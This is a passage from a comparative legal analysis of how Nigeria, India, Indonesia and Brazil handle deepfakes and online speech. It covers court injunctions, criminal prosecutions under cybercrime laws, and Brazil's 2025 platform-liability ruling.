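Nigeria's Court of Appeal upheld section 24 in 2019, finding it clear enough and within constitutional limits. Campaigners then had more success at the Community Court of Justice of ECOWAS, the West African regional bloc, which hears human rights complaints directly from individuals and organisations. In July 2020, in a case brought by the Nigerian non-profit Laws and Rights Awareness Initiatives, the court held that section 24 violated the guarantees of free expression in the African Charter on Human and Peoples' Rights and the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. Much like the Indian court, it reasoned that undefined terms gave no fair warning and that the restriction went further than a democratic society needs. It ordered Nigeria to repeal or amend the section, and ruled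 against the section again in March 2022 in a case brought by another Nigerian group, SERAP.

ECOWAS judgments bind the state, but the court has no means of enforcing them. Section 24 stayed as it was until 2024, when an amendment limited the false-message offence to messages intended to cause a breakdown of law and order or threaten life.

### The governments' defence

Indonesia's government has made the fullest case for laws of this kind. The Republic of Indonesia's *Pendapat Akhir Presiden*, the president's closing statement to parliament on the second revision of the ITE law, relied on the constitution, which allows laws to restrict freedoms in order to secure respect for other people's rights and meet the just demands of morality, religious values, security and public order. Officials presented the disputed articles as a drafting problem. In The Jakarta Post's *ITE law aims to protect,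 manage electronic information, transactions* (2016), the communications minister, Rudiantara, called the law a pioneer in protecting people who use information technology and described the changes then before parliament as minor. One change added an explanation to prevent conflicting readings of the defamation paragraph.

The Republic of Indonesia (2024) acknowledged in the preamble to its 2024 amendment that the law still caused "multiple interpretations and controversy". In *Wajah Baru UU ITE*, published on the communications ministry's legal site, Josua Sitompul calls the amended text more progressive and comprehensive. AJI (2025), Indonesia's alliance of independent journalists, still finds several of its articles problematic.

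Victims need these laws, as their defenders argue, but not necessarily the vague parts. In India, the court struck down the vaguest section, 66A, entirely. One of its clauses, on messages meant to deceive the recipient about their origin, would have fit the cloned voice. But the scammer in the example still faces a charge under section 66D and the classmate under section 67, and neither charge depended on section 66A. Nigeria is a harder case, because the charge that best fits the fake nude there comes from section 24, which the ECOWAS Court told the government to repeal or amend. Full repeal would have left the student with much weaker offences to rely on.

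## Indian court injunctions against deepfakes, from 2023

In November 2023 a deepfake video spread across Indian social media. It put the face of the film actress Rashmika Mandanna on footage of Zara Patel, a British-Indian influencer, stepping into a lift. Within weeks Prime Minister Narendra Modi warned the country about deepfakes, citing a clip of himself dancing, but fact-checkers found that the clip showed a look-alike and was not made with AI. Ministers promised new rules, but these did not come until February 2026. In the meantime the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology wrote to the platforms, and famous people went to court.

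### The ministry's advisories

In late December 2023, the ministry sent social media platforms an advisory telling them to apply the existing rules for intermediaries to deepfakes. The next advisory, on 1 March 2024, went much further. It told platforms to get the "explicit permission of the Government of India" before offering Indian users any AI model that was under test or unreliable, according to LatestLY, an Indian news site. Every generative model makes mistakes, so the demand could have covered all of them. The advisory came about a week after Google's Gemini chatbot angered the government with its answer to a question about whether Modi was a fascist.

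Start-ups objected, and on 15 March the ministry replaced the advisory with one that dropped the permission requirement but kept the request to label AI-generated content. The new version went to only eight large intermediaries, according to the legal news site Mondaq.

Advisories are not binding under Indian law, as IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, points out, and the ministry can't fine a company merely for ignoring one. They still matter because an intermediary keeps its safe harbour only if it follows the government's 2021 rules, and an advisory shows how the ministry interprets those rules. A platform that disagrees takes the risk that a judge will side with the ministry. The demand that companies seek permission was weak even as a reading of the rules, since no rule required a licence to release software. *India's Nimble AI Approach* (Nachiappan, 2024) treats the quick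 reversal as a sign of agility. The ministry could both issue and reverse the demand quickly because an advisory needs no consultation or vote.

### How a personality-rights suit works

Personality rights are a person's legal control over the use of their name, face, voice and likeness. No Indian statute names these rights, so lawyers build claims from other areas of law. The Delhi High Court's order in *Ajay alias Vishal Veeru Devgan v. The Artists Planet & Ors*, which the film actor Ajay Devgn obtained on 27 November 2025, clearly shows the procedure.

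Devgn's lawyers relied on the constitution's guarantees of liberty and expression, performers' rights under the Copyright Act, his trade marks in his stage name, and passing off, the common-law wrong of misleading the public about who makes or endorses a product. Their complaint concerned both money, because sellers and advertisers were using a persona that brands pay for, and dignity, because the fakes included pornography.

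Devgn's suit named 17 defendants. Some had done the things he complained of, including a booking site that offered him for events, a poster seller, a YouTube channel and four Facebook pages. Amazon, Meta, X and several others were included mainly to carry out the judge's orders, and two government departments were included because they tell internet providers what to block. The last defendant was "John Doe", a stand-in for unidentified uploaders. Indian lawyers often call this defendant Ashok Kumar, so the name appears in many of these cases.

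Justice Manmeet Pritam Singh Arora excused Devgn from the mediation that commercial claimants must normally try first, because he wanted urgent relief. She then granted an ex parte interim injunction, a temporary order made without hearing the people it restrains. Lawyers for Google, Meta and Amazon attended and said they would comply, but nobody appeared for the accused uploaders. To get an interim injunction, a claimant must show that the case looks sound on first reading, that refusing the order would cause more harm than granting it, and that money could not repair the injury later.

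The injunction forbids misuse of Devgn's persona in general terms, but the removals depend on a schedule of links that starts on page 20 of the 61-page order. Many of the links lead to stickers and hoodies. The defendants had 72 hours to remove the listed items, and Google or Meta had to remove them if an uploader on their platforms did not. The platforms also had four weeks to hand over the subscriber details of anonymous accounts, so that Devgn could name the John Doe defendants. If an identical copy appeared later, he could write directly to the platform, which had 48 hours to remove it or state its objections.

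Arora left up some fan-page posts that were neither commercial nor obscene until their owner could respond. She also noted that Devgn could have reported the obscene pictures through the 24-hour complaints process in the 2021 rules, and warned that future claimants who skipped this step might not get an ex parte order.

Judges take more care when a copy is a whole website. In the Delhi High Court's *Alakh Pandey v. John Doe(s) and Ors* (2026), a suit by the founder of an online tutoring company, Justice Anup Jairam Bhambhani let the claimant send sworn details of a mirror site to the internet provider or domain registrar. The provider or registrar only had to make a technical check that the site was a mirror, and the claimant had to apply at the same time to add the site to the suit. Bhambhani explained that intermediaries must stay neutral to keep their safe harbour, so they can't block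 sites merely because a claimant asks.

### The leading orders

The doctrine predates deepfakes. In 2010 the Delhi High Court ruled against shops selling dolls that imitated the singer Daler Mehndi, and judges still cite the case. The first major order covering AI came in September 2023, two months before the Mandanna video. Justice Prathiba Singh barred 16 defendants from exploiting the actor Anil Kapoor's name, image, voice or catchphrase, with AI or otherwise. She reasoned mainly that endorsements are a large part of a celebrity's livelihood, which the law should not let strangers destroy. She wrote that free speech protects news, satire and genuine criticism, but not uses that tarnish a person or endanger their livelihood.

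In July 2024 Justice R. I. Chagla of the Bombay High Court considered a suit by the singer Arijit Singh against companies whose software could turn any recording into his voice. Chagla held that offering such a tool without Singh's permission itself violates his rights, because it enables others to misuse his voice. Ten days earlier Chagla had dealt with investment fraud in *National Stock Exchange Of India v. Meta Platforms Inc* (2024), after fake videos showed the exchange's chief executive recommending shares.

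Suits then became routine. The filmmaker Karan Johar won an order in September 2025 on much the same reasoning as Kapoor's (Verdictum, *Celebrity Entitled To Safeguard His Interest Against Misuse Of Personality Attributes*). *Borrowed Clothes* (Verma, 2026) reports that by late 2026 a film star, cricketer or television personality was suing in the Delhi High Court almost every week.

Some of the 2026 orders widened the right. In January the Delhi court protected Akira Nandan, who was not yet a celebrity, because he had a "noticeable presence" in entertainment (Hogan Lovells, *Akira Nandan v. Sambhawaami Studios LLP & Ors*). In February the singer Jubin Nautiyal obtained an ex parte order against AI platforms (Sourav, 2026, *Delhi HC Grants Jubin Nautiyal Ex Parte Injunction Against AI Platforms*). In March the actress Sonakshi Sinha won against Character Technologies, the American company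 behind the chatbot service Character.AI. The law firm Maheshwari & Co. interprets that judgment to mean that a technology platform may not freely replicate a person's identity (*Delhi High Court Reinforces Celebrity Rights in AI Misuse*).

Other judges took a narrower view of personality rights. In May Justice Tushar Rao Gedela refused to treat every academic success as a source of such rights, in a dispute between tutoring companies over the top scorer in a law-school entrance exam. He said that would lead to "absurdity and incongruity", according to Punjab Kesari's *Delhi High Court cautions against over-expansive interpretation of personality rights* (2026). In August Bhambhani wrote that the concept put forward by Pandey's lawyers "may be over broad". He limited relief to sexually vulgar content, unlicensed money-making and impersonation, so that nobody could use the right to suppress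 reports of wrongdoing, caricature or parody.

### Politicians as claimants

Film stars usually sue over deepfake advertisements or pornography, while politicians often sue over deepfakes that comment on politics. How the claim is legally classified matters more in the politicians' cases.

Deepfakes falsely showed the Congress MP Shashi Tharoor praising Pakistan's diplomacy. In May 2026 the Delhi court told X to remove one video, asked Meta to keep certain Instagram reels inaccessible, and barred misuse of his voice and "signature oratorical cadence" (The Week, 2026). His case was fairly easy, because such clips deceive people about what an elected politician said and do not help anyone criticise his real views.

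Raghav Chadha used the same phrase, "signature oratorical cadence", when he asked for protection after he left the Aam Aadmi Party for Modi's BJP and AI videos mocking him followed. In *Raghav Chadha v. Ashok Kumar John Doe and Ors* (Delhi High Court, 1 July 2026), Justice Subramonium Prasad found that the suit had nothing to do with personality rights, which concern unauthorised uses that make the public think a person has endorsed something. Chadha's lawyer dropped that part of the claim and argued defamation instead.

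The change of label brought in a much stricter test. Under an English rule from 1891, which India's Supreme Court applied in a 2024 case involving Bloomberg, a judge should not stop publication before trial unless the material is malicious or "palpably false". Prasad reviewed 52 items and ordered the removal of six as profane and vulgar, according to SCC Online's *Public Figures Must Tolerate Political Satire, But Not Vulgar AI Deepfakes*. He left the rest up as satire that a politician has to tolerate. The satirists might have lost far more if the claim had been treated as one about personality rights, since the Devgn order does not mention the Bloomberg test.

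### The Gadkari order

Five weeks later the Bombay High Court faced a harder case. Nitin Gadkari, the road transport minister, sued Meta, X, Google and unknown users over AI videos and posts alleging that he and his family had profited illegally from E20, the government's programme to sell petrol containing 20 per cent ethanol. He asked for 110 million rupees (about $1.3 million) in damages. According to The Pioneer's *Bombay HC Orders Takedown of AI Deepfakes Targeting Gadkari* (2026), he argued that the petroleum ministry runs the programme, that the allegations were false, and that he did not want to curb fair criticism. Deccan Chronicle's *Bombay HC Directs X, Meta, Google To Take Down Defamatory AI Deepfakes* (2026) reported that his petition also objected to claims that his son Nikhil runs CIAN Agro Industries.

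The posts mixed fabricated video of Gadkari with the political accusation that the ethanol policy benefits his family. The opposition Congress party had made a version of that accusation in 2025, and Gadkari denied it.

On 5 August Justice Arif Doctor ordered the platforms to remove everything Gadkari had listed, finding it "per se defamatory", according to Live Law. Meta and Google agreed. Gadkari could report further abusive posts and deepfakes directly to the platforms, and doubtful cases could return to court. *Bombay High Court orders takedown of deepfakes, AI images linking Nitin Gadkari* (Joshi, 2026) reports that Meta's lawyer warned that "there may be some content which may be fair". Gadkari's lawyer replied that he was not trying to stop fair criticism, and the judge agreed that the case was not about criticism. According to ETV Bharat, however, the court said that public criticism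 of this sort on social media is inappropriate.

The order has a fair defence, since the two largest platforms did not contest the removals, the judge had looked at some of the material and found it "absolutely vile and abusive", and he left a way back to court. But his reported remarks are about how abusive the posts were, and an abusive post's accusation of corruption may still be true. The Supreme Court's 2024 test requires malice or palpable falsity, and Prasad had applied it one item at a time. The arrangement for future posts is even more worrying. A minister decides what to report, and a company with little reason to defend a stranger's video then decides what to do about it. The person who posted it may never learn that the case was arguable.

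X complied less readily than the other platforms. *Nitin Gadkari E20 Deepfakes* (Benwal, 2026) reports that on 2 September Doctor repeated his order, told X to comply and directed the platforms to remove new content. Politicians continued to go to court, and in October the Delhi court restrained deepfakes and false quotations of Kangana Ranaut, an actress and BJP member of parliament, according to *Delhi High Court Protects Actor And BJP MP Kangana Ranaut's Personality Rights* (Thapliyal, 2026).

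### Speed, cost and weak reasons

Injunctions are very fast for someone who can sue. According to SCC Online's *From Fake Quotes to Fake Merchandise*, when the cricketer Yuvraj Singh won one in July 2026, the judge said violators deserve "a heavy hand" and gave Amazon, Flipkart and Meta 36 hours to comply and two merchandise sellers 24. The Assam criminal case, by contrast, was still stalled almost a year after the arrest.

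Few victims could bring a case like Devgn's, in which ten lawyers appeared for him. The Delhi High Court generally hears civil suits directly only if the claimant values them above 20 million rupees (about $240,000), and the filing fee rises with the value. The claim also nearly requires fame, because Arora held that celebrity status itself gave Devgn property rights in his personality. The Assam homemaker had no commercial persona to protect, so she could only have sued for something like invasion of privacy or defamation. Arora's answer to the cost problem is the free complaint to the platform. This is sensible where platforms respond properly, but Instagram at first did not when the helpline reported fake nudes.

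The reasoning in these orders is often thin. SpicyIP's *A Course Correction That Wasn't* (2026), a post on an Indian intellectual property blog, argues that judges restrain uses that only loosely suggest a person without asking whether anyone was confused or made money, and that they blur the right to sell one's image with the right to privacy. Its main examples include a suit by the television host Rajat Sharma, in which the court blocked a parody of the name of his show, "Aap Ki Adalat". Its main target is an order for Acharya Balkrishna, the business partner of the yoga guru Ramdev, which Gedela made six weeks before he warned about absurdity.

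A judge ruling ex parte hears only one side, so mistakes are likely. In Nandan's case, the lawyers later jointly told the court that the January order contained errors, and the Delhi High Court had to clarify which directions applied to whom. Some supposed deepfakes also aren't deepfakes. In April 2024 the BJP spokesman Gaurav Bhatia complained of 19 tweets and videos, and Jain, a journalist who examined them, found that several appeared to be memes or ordinary edited images.

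Interim orders can go unchallenged for months, even though their provisional status is the usual excuse for explaining them only briefly. Arora set the next hearing in Devgn's case for five months later, and an anonymous fan page has little incentive to hire a lawyer and contest the order. Platforms sometimes argue on users' behalf. In Ramdev's suit in February 2026, X defended satire and fair comment and objected to blocking whole accounts, according to Rediff's *Satire should be protected in personality rights cases, X tells HC* (2026). The judge still ordered the major platforms to take down or block the listed links.

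The suits have had the least effect on the makers of AI tools. Singh, Nautiyal and Sinha did sue such companies, and Chagla's reasoning would let any well-known singer do so. But each order protects one person, so a company can comply by blocking one name and go on cloning everyone else. Devgn's lawyers sought broader limits. They objected to a YouTube setting that lets creators offer their videos for AI training, and argued that people should need permission to use his name as a prompt. None of Arora's specific directions dealt with training. An order against prompts could work against a hosted service such as Midjourney, but not against open-weight models.

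## Criminal cases in Indonesia and Nigeria, from 2024

Disputes over fake or offensive content in Indonesia and Nigeria have gone mostly to the police, whereas famous people in India brought civil suits over deepfakes. Indonesia and Nigeria both narrowed their speech offences in early 2024, so the cases since then show how the reformed laws work.

### Indonesia's 2024 amendment and the rulings of April 2025

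The second amendment to Indonesia's electronic-transactions (ITE) law took effect on 2 January 2024. It cut the sentence for defamation and added a definition to the obscenity article, 27(1), which now covers showing nudity, genitals or sexual activity that offends the norms of the time and place. The article exempts works of art and acts done in the public interest or in self-defence. The self-defence exemption might have spared Baiq Nuril, who was convicted of distributing a recording of her headmaster's phone call.

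The amendment also made it an offence, under Article 28(3), to knowingly spread a false statement that causes unrest, punishable by up to six years in prison. This article soon became the main law on hoaxes, because in March 2024 the Constitutional Court struck down the 1946 provisions that prosecutors had used.

On 29 April 2025 the same court narrowed the amended law in two judgments. Daniel Frits Maurits Tangkilisan, an environmental campaigner, brought the first case after a court on Java sentenced him to prison over a Facebook comment about shrimp farms and a higher court freed him. The constitutional judges held that only an individual can be the victim of online defamation, not a government body, a company, a profession or a group with a shared identity.

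A state prosecutor, Jovi Andrea Bachtiar, brought the second case. In *Putusan Nomor 115/PUU-XXII/2024*, the Constitutional Court (Mahkamah Konstitusi) interpreted "unrest" in the false-news article as disorder in physical space, so an uproar that stays online does not qualify.

Under these rulings, if someone posts a fake video of a minister announcing a new tax, the minister can complain of defamation but the ministry can't, and the false-news offence applies only if the video leads to disorder offline. Neither case involved Article 35, the forgery offence, which has a twelve-year maximum sentence and requires neither unrest nor a complaint from the person shown.

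### The Prabowo aid videos

Police used Article 35 against the men who offered fake government aid with deepfakes of President Prabowo Subianto. They arrested the first, a 29-year-old identified as AMA, in Central Lampung, Sumatra, on 16 January 2025. According to Polda Kepri's *INP Arrests Suspect Behind Deepfake Scams Impersonating Officials* (2025), a provincial police notice, his videos showed Prabowo and Vice President Gibran Rakabuming Raka promoting the aid, with a WhatsApp number attached. Over four months, 11 people sent him about 30 million rupiah ($1,800) in "administrative fees". Abidin (2025), a legal columnist, writes of hundreds of victims in 20 provinces, but those figures seem to belong to the second suspect's case.

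The second suspect, JS, took 65 million rupiah from about 100 people. Police arrested him on 4 February. Indonesia Sentinel (2025) reports that they charged him under Article 35 and under Article 378 of the Criminal Code, the ordinary fraud offence, which carried a maximum of four years. He had downloaded other people's clips and added his own phone number. Article 35 covers altering electronic information as well as forging it, and the added number changed what viewers were supposed to do, so the charge could apply even though he had not made the clips himself. The police laboratory ran face-detection software on the videos and found the faces "nearly 100 percent fake".

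By late April police had handed both men over to prosecutors, according to the OECD's *Legal Action Taken Over Deepfake Fraud Impersonating President and Officials* (2025), an entry in an AI incident monitor.

At least one case led to a conviction. Nasution and Annisa (2026), in *Pertimbangan Hukum Hakim terhadap Pelaku Pengguna Manipulasi Informasi Elektronik*, analyse a 2025 judgment of the district court at Gunung Sugih, the seat of Central Lampung. They don't name the defendant, who is probably AMA given the place and the facts. The judges found that he had deliberately used deepfake technology to make it seem that state officials were giving money away, and that this met every element of Article 35. They treated the harm to the public as an aggravating factor, and his confession, clean record and polite behaviour in court as mitigating factors. Nasution and Annisa don't report the length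 of the sentence.

Their objection concerns the principle of legality, which bars punishing anyone for an act that was not already a crime. Indonesian judges may interpret the wording of an offence broadly, but they may not extend the offence by analogy to conduct not covered by its wording. Nasution and Annisa say the court needed a broad interpretation to count a deepfake as "manipulation", and they want the government to write specific rules on AI, particularly deepfakes.

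This concern seems overstated, at least for fraud. Article 35 doesn't specify a method, and a fake presidential announcement with a payment attached is about as plain an example as there could be. It is less clear how the article applies to a synthetic image that nobody is supposed to believe.

### The Bandung student

A student of art and design at the Bandung Institute of Technology (ITB), whom police identified as SSS, posted an AI-generated picture on X of President Prabowo Subianto kissing his predecessor, Joko Widodo. Somebody reported it on 24 March 2025, and police arrested her on 7 May, eight days after the Constitutional Court's two rulings. VOI's *Prabowo Subianto And Jokowi's Kiss Meme* lists the charges as obscenity under Article 27(1) and manipulation under Article 51(1), which sets the penalty for breaking Article 35. The maximum sentence was twelve years in prison, the same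 as for the men who ran the aid scams.

*The Creator of the Jokowi-Prabowo Meme Must Not Be Criminalized!*, a statement by the Southeast Asian digital rights group SAFEnet, argues that the picture did not meet the elements of either offence. On Article 35, it says that she did not mean the picture to look authentic, because she had openly said she made it with AI to criticise the lack of AI rules. On Article 27(1), it says that the picture showed no nudity or genitals, that a kiss on the lips is affection and not sexual activity, and that the 2024 amendment exempts art anyway.

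The Article 35 argument is the stronger one. A prosecutor could reply that a picture can spread without its explanation, and that the offence depends on what she intended when she posted it, not on what she wrote afterwards. But it is hard to believe that she expected anyone to take it for a news photograph. The obscenity argument is weaker because the definition refers to prevailing social norms, and a conservative judge might well find that a kiss between two men offends them. Her defence would then depend on the art exemption.

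A defamation charge would have required a complaint from Prabowo or Widodo in person, and would not normally have allowed police to hold her before trial.

Investigators suspended her detention on Sunday 11 May at the request of the student, her parents, her lawyers and the university, according to the Indonesian National Police's *INP Grants Detention Suspension for ITB Student in Meme Case* (2025). She had apologised to both men by then, and her university thanked the president and the police chief. The Jakarta Post's *Police release ITB student arrested over indecent meme* (2025) noted that it was unclear whether police would drop the case. There seems to be no public report of a trial or formal closure, so it appears no judge has ruled on SAFEnet's argument.

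### The new Criminal Code and the cases of 2026

On 2 January 2026 Indonesia replaced its 1918 Dutch colonial Criminal Code with a new one, which took over several offences from the ITE law, including obscenity and defamation. Obscenity is now part of a pornography article with a maximum sentence of ten years. Written defamation carries up to eighteen months, with a third more when the offender uses information technology. The new code also has its own false-news offence, again tied to unrest.

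For political deepfakes, the most important change is that insulting the president became a crime again. The Constitutional Court had abolished the earlier offence in 2006. Article 218 of the new Code allows up to three years in prison for attacking the honour or dignity of the president or vice president. It exempts acts in the public interest or self-defence, and a related article requires the president or vice president to make the complaint. A student who made a similar kissing picture could now be charged with this more specific offence, which carries a quarter of Article 35's maximum sentence. Police may still use Article 35, however, because it remains in the ITE law and makes it easier to start a case.

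The Code also made it a crime to insult the government or state institutions, but the Constitutional Court struck those provisions down in August 2026. Dewi (2026) reports in *MK Kabulkan Gugatan, Pasal Penghinaan Resmi Dihapus dari KUHP* that Article 240 had allowed up to eighteen months in prison and that Article 241 covered spreading the insulting material. The judges reasoned that institutions have no feelings, so their dignity is not comparable to a person's honour, and that public bodies must be open to criticism. The petitioners had warned that the vague word "insult" could make satire and academic judgments criminal. The case did not cover Article 218.

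A petition that Mahkamah Konstitusi registered as case 50/PUU-XXIV/2026 also challenged Article 35, together with hate-speech provisions from both the ITE law and the new Code, which suggests that the two statutes are easily combined in one set of charges. Months later, on 7 October 2026, the Central Jakarta District Court found Khariq Anhar, a student at the University of Riau, guilty of manipulating electronic information and sentenced him to five months in prison, according to Simanjuntak (2026), in *Khariq Anhar Dihukum 5 Bulan Penjara Terkait Kasus Timpa Teks Demo Agustus*. He had placed text over a post during the protests of August 2025, a common practice online that requires no AI.

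Officials have also continued to report AI content to the police. In August 2026 a deepfake showed Yandri Susanto, the minister for villages, saying that small village shops would have to close once the government's new village cooperatives opened. Liputan6's *Mendes Yandri Jadi Korban Deepfake, 73 Akun Dilaporkan ke Bareskrim* (2026) reports a complaint to the national police against 73 accounts. The minister has a better case than the police had against the Bandung student, since a shopkeeper might well have believed the video. But many of the 73 accounts almost certainly belong to people who only reposted it. Article 35 fits them badly because reposting a clip unchanged does not create or alter anything, and the false-news article requires proof that they knew the clip was false and that disorder followed.

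The same month, West Java police made arrests in Cimahi, near Bandung, over an AI video of Prabowo and threats against him on the social network Threads. Liputan6, in *Ini Motif Tiga Warga Cimahi Bikin Deepfake AI dan Ancam Prabowo* (2026), reports that three people were involved and that they wanted to make an account more popular. Wicaksono (2026), in *Polisi Tetapkan Dua Tersangka Terkait Unggahan Prabowo–Iran di Threads*, describes two suspects and posts about the president's remarks on Iran's nuclear programme. Amnesty International Indonesia, in *Release citizens arrested for social media posts on Prabowo's Iran statement* (2026), also counts two, says the charge was incitement, and asks why the government did not simply clarify what the president had said. If the posts threatened violence, the police had a reason to act apart from the video. Reports that group a deepfake, a threat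 and a political comment together make it hard to tell which of them led to the arrests.

### Nigeria's narrower section 24

Nigeria's amendment, which President Bola Tinubu signed in February 2024, rewrote the first part of section 24 of the Cybercrimes Act, the cyberstalking offence. It removed the references to grossly offensive, indecent, obscene and menacing messages, and to the purposes of causing annoyance, insult or needless anxiety. The first part still criminalises pornographic messages, and messages that the sender knows to be false and sends to cause a breakdown of law and order or a threat to life. The maximum penalty is three years in prison, a fine of 7 million naira, or both. More serious offences covering threats and extortion stayed in the second part of the section.

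The new text largely complies with the ECOWAS Court's order, but prosecutions of reporters have continued. On 22 November 2026, the national newspaper ThisDay ran the headline *Cybercrimes Act as Weapon Against Journalism* (2026). Nine days later, Fisayo Soyombo and Daniel Ojukwu of the Foundation for Investigative Journalism pleaded not guilty at the Federal High Court in Abuja to five counts under the amended Act. allAfrica's *Nigeria* (2026) reports that the charges arise from five articles, published between November 2023 and January 2024, about alleged irregularities in public spending.

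The judge, Joyce Abdulmalik, sent both men to Kuje prison and said she would hear the first witness before considering bail. That witness, an aide in the office of the president's adviser on the Sustainable Development Goals, appeared on 8 December (Nnochiri 2026, *Nigeria*). Partway through the hearing, the director of public prosecutions asked for a pause because the attorney-general, Lateef Fagbemi, had called a meeting with the parties. By then the defendants had spent a week in prison, and Fagbemi was unsure how to handle the case.

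All five articles appeared before the amendment became law. If the court applies the new wording, and the counts rest on the false-message clause, prosecutors must show that the journalists knew their stories were false and published them to cause disorder or endanger life, an unlikely purpose for articles about public accounts. If the court applies the old wording, the journalists face the version that a regional court has twice found to violate free expression. A trial may eventually settle which wording applies, but the journalists went to prison before anyone argued the question.

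Other recent cases are mixed. In October 2026 a court struck out cybercrime charges against a man accused of threatening a state governor, after the prosecution withdrew them (Premium Times, *Court strikes cybercrime charges against man accused of threatening governor*, 2026). A report the same month covered two women accused of spreading a false story online that another woman had killed her husband's first wife (Tsa, *Court fixes Nov. 12 for arraignment of 2 over cyberstalking*, 2026). The complainant in that case is a private citizen with a serious grievance, since a rumour of murder can put someone in danger. In July a 19-year-old appeared before an Abuja magistrate over alleged cyberbullying and kidnap threats (Aderinola, *Police arrest man over alleged cyberbullying, kidnap threats*, 2026). The amendment did not change the law on such threats.

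None of these cases appears to involve AI. A news search for Nigerian prosecutions over AI-made video found only similar cases and no conviction for a deepfake. A single search is weak evidence that there has been none, because Nigerian trial courts publish few judgments and the offences don't mention tools. A charge of impersonation under section 22 reads the same whether the impostor used a stolen photograph or a generated face. The Economic and Financial Crimes Commission, the country's anti-fraud agency, counted 4,111 convictions in 2024, a large share for online fraud. Some of those people may have used generative AI without anyone recording it.

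### Whose complaints the police pursue

Indonesian authorities used Article 35 both against scammers who took people's money with a fake video of the president and against a student whose picture of a president officials disliked. The article already requires intent to deceive, which the scammers had and the student lacked, since she did not mean viewers to believe her picture. Police and prosecutors who took that requirement seriously would have charged only the scammers. A judge could have enforced it, but the student's case never reached one.

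The aid scams are also limited evidence that police serve ordinary victims well, because the deepfakes used the president's face. The police might have worked just as hard for 11 people who had lost 30 million rupiah to a deepfake of a village headman, but these cases don't show that they would.

SAFEnet says that the authorities move with "lightning speed" when a deepfake targets public officials, while ordinary victims wait. "Lightning speed" is a little overstated, since police took six weeks to arrest the student after the report, and AMA had been running his scheme for four months. The claim about ordinary victims has better support. SAFEnet describes a mother who told the South Jakarta police that someone had sexually harassed her child with a manipulated picture of the child in underwear, and they rejected her report. The Jakarta regional police accepted a second report only after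 the case went viral on Twitter, and by then the alleged perpetrator had used the ITE law against the mother. SAFEnet adds that deepfakes targeted women politicians during the 2024 elections, and that police had resolved none of these cases by May 2025.

The 2024 amendment should help someone in the mother's position, because the defamation article now excuses statements made in the public interest or in self-defence. But the excuse is most useful in court, and it does not stop the other side from filing a complaint or the police from summoning her to answer it.

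Similar cases have involved university students. In Bali a student allegedly took screenshots from women's Instagram accounts and used them to make pornographic content. In November 2025 Central Java police named a university student in Semarang as a suspect over AI-made sexual images of pupils at his former school. In July 2026 a student at a state university in Surakarta, also in Central Java, told police that someone had made AI pornography of her and spread it through Telegram and Instagram. Utama (2026), in *Awal Mula Mahasiswi Solo Jadi Korban Pornografi Deepfake*, reports that there were dozens of photographs and two videos, and that police were investigating how they spread.

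Investigators in Surakarta can choose from several offences. The new Code's pornography article covers both making and distributing pornography. Article 35 applies if the maker wanted the pictures to look real, and it carries a higher maximum penalty. Indonesia's 2022 data protection law sets a maximum of six years in prison for falsifying someone's personal data for gain in a way that can harm others, but a man who did it out of spite could deny that he gained anything. SAFEnet wants police to use that law and the 2022 law on sexual violence, and complains that they hesitate to. Their hesitation over the sexual violence law is partly understandable, because its clause on sexual images mentions recording a person but not generating images of her.

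Nigeria's amendment left victims of fake nudes better off than its critics might have feared. Lawmakers kept "pornographic" in section 24, so sending a fake nude is still an offence, and demanding money by threatening to publish one is still extortion. The Act's child-abuse section also covers realistic images of a minor, which should include AI-generated ones. But like the obscenity laws of Indonesia and India, the pornography clause does not depend on consent, so it also applies to a woman who forwards a fake nude of herself to a friend to ask for advice.

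Nobody appears to publish figures on how often complaints about sexual deepfakes lead to a conviction in either country. Neither country's police seem to report how many such complaints they receive, how many they reject at the counter, or how many end in a charge. SAFEnet recorded 36 digital rights violations involving AI-manipulated images in Indonesia in 2024, but these are only the cases that reached one organisation, and not all of them are sexual.

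## Brazil's new platform liability rules, 2025

Victims in Brazil, like the student in Surakarta, depend on the police to find anonymous offenders, but since 2025 they have had a much stronger claim against the platforms that carry the offenders' material. Most of the change came from the Supreme Court, which rewrote the rules on when a platform must pay for harm its users cause. Congress also passed a child-safety law known as the Digital ECA and lengthened the sentence for people who use AI to abuse women.

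### Article 19 and its exception

Under article 19 of the Marco Civil da Internet, Brazil's internet law of 2014, a platform owed damages for a user's post only if it had disobeyed a court order to remove that post. *Supreme Court themes 533 and 987*, an entry in Stanford's WILMAP database of liability law, notes that most notice-and-takedown systems protect platforms less. The article's stated purpose, quoted by Itabira Online, was to secure free expression and prevent censorship. Congress did not want companies deleting posts to avoid lawsuits. India's Supreme Court gave a similar reason in its 2015 Shreya Singhal judgment.

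Article 21 made an exception for nude and sexual images published without the consent of the "participants". A platform became liable if it left such an image up after a participant or a legal representative complained. That wording fits leaked recordings, but a woman whose face an app has pasted onto another body did not participate in the image, so a platform could argue that article 19 applied and wait for a court order. People whose faces appeared in scam advertisements had no such exception.

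The Supreme Court (STF) took up the question through two older cases. In one, a schoolteacher sued over a community that existed to insult her on Orkut, Google's defunct social network. According to the STF's *Responsabilidade de plataformas digitais por conteúdo de terceiros*, the lower courts ordered Google to delete the community and compensate her, and Google appealed, arguing that it owed nothing because it had deleted the community as ordered. The other case concerned a fake Facebook profile in a woman's name.

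### The Supreme Court's ruling

On 26 June 2025 the court held, by eight votes to three, that article 19 was partly unconstitutional because it gave too little protection to fundamental rights and democracy. The judges kept the statute's text but issued numbered rules that all Brazilian courts must follow until Congress passes a new law. They settled the final wording on 17 June 2026, after 13 requests for clarification. The STF's *Proposta consolidada Ministro Dias Toffoli* sets out that version, which applies from 5 August 2025 and also covers older posts that stayed online after that date.

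A private notice is now enough to make a platform liable for most content that amounts to a crime or a civil wrong, if the platform leaves it up. The platform shares liability with the author, and the victim can collect the whole sum from either. The same rule applies to accounts reported as fake. The 2026 wording added a defence for a platform that reviewed the post carefully and had reasonable doubt that it was unlawful. Baker McKenzie's *Brazil STF clarifies liability framework for application providers* advises companies to keep records of these reviews, especially when they decide to leave a post up.

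The court kept the old rule for offences against honour, which are defamation, insult and false accusations of crime. A platform may remove such posts after a complaint, but it owes damages only if it disobeys a court order. Once a judge has ruled against a post, every social network must remove identical copies when notified, without a new lawsuit. The old rule also still covers email, private messages and closed video calls.

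For paid advertisements, paid boosting and artificial mechanisms that spread unlawful content, the court presumes that the platform is at fault, even if nobody has complained. The platform can avoid liability by proving that it acted diligently and within a reasonable time. Oliveira, Palhares and colleagues (2025), in *Constitucionalidade do Artigo 19 do Marco Civil da Internet*, analysed the original wording, which presumed "liability". The judges changed this to a presumption of fault to rule out strict liability, which requires no fault.

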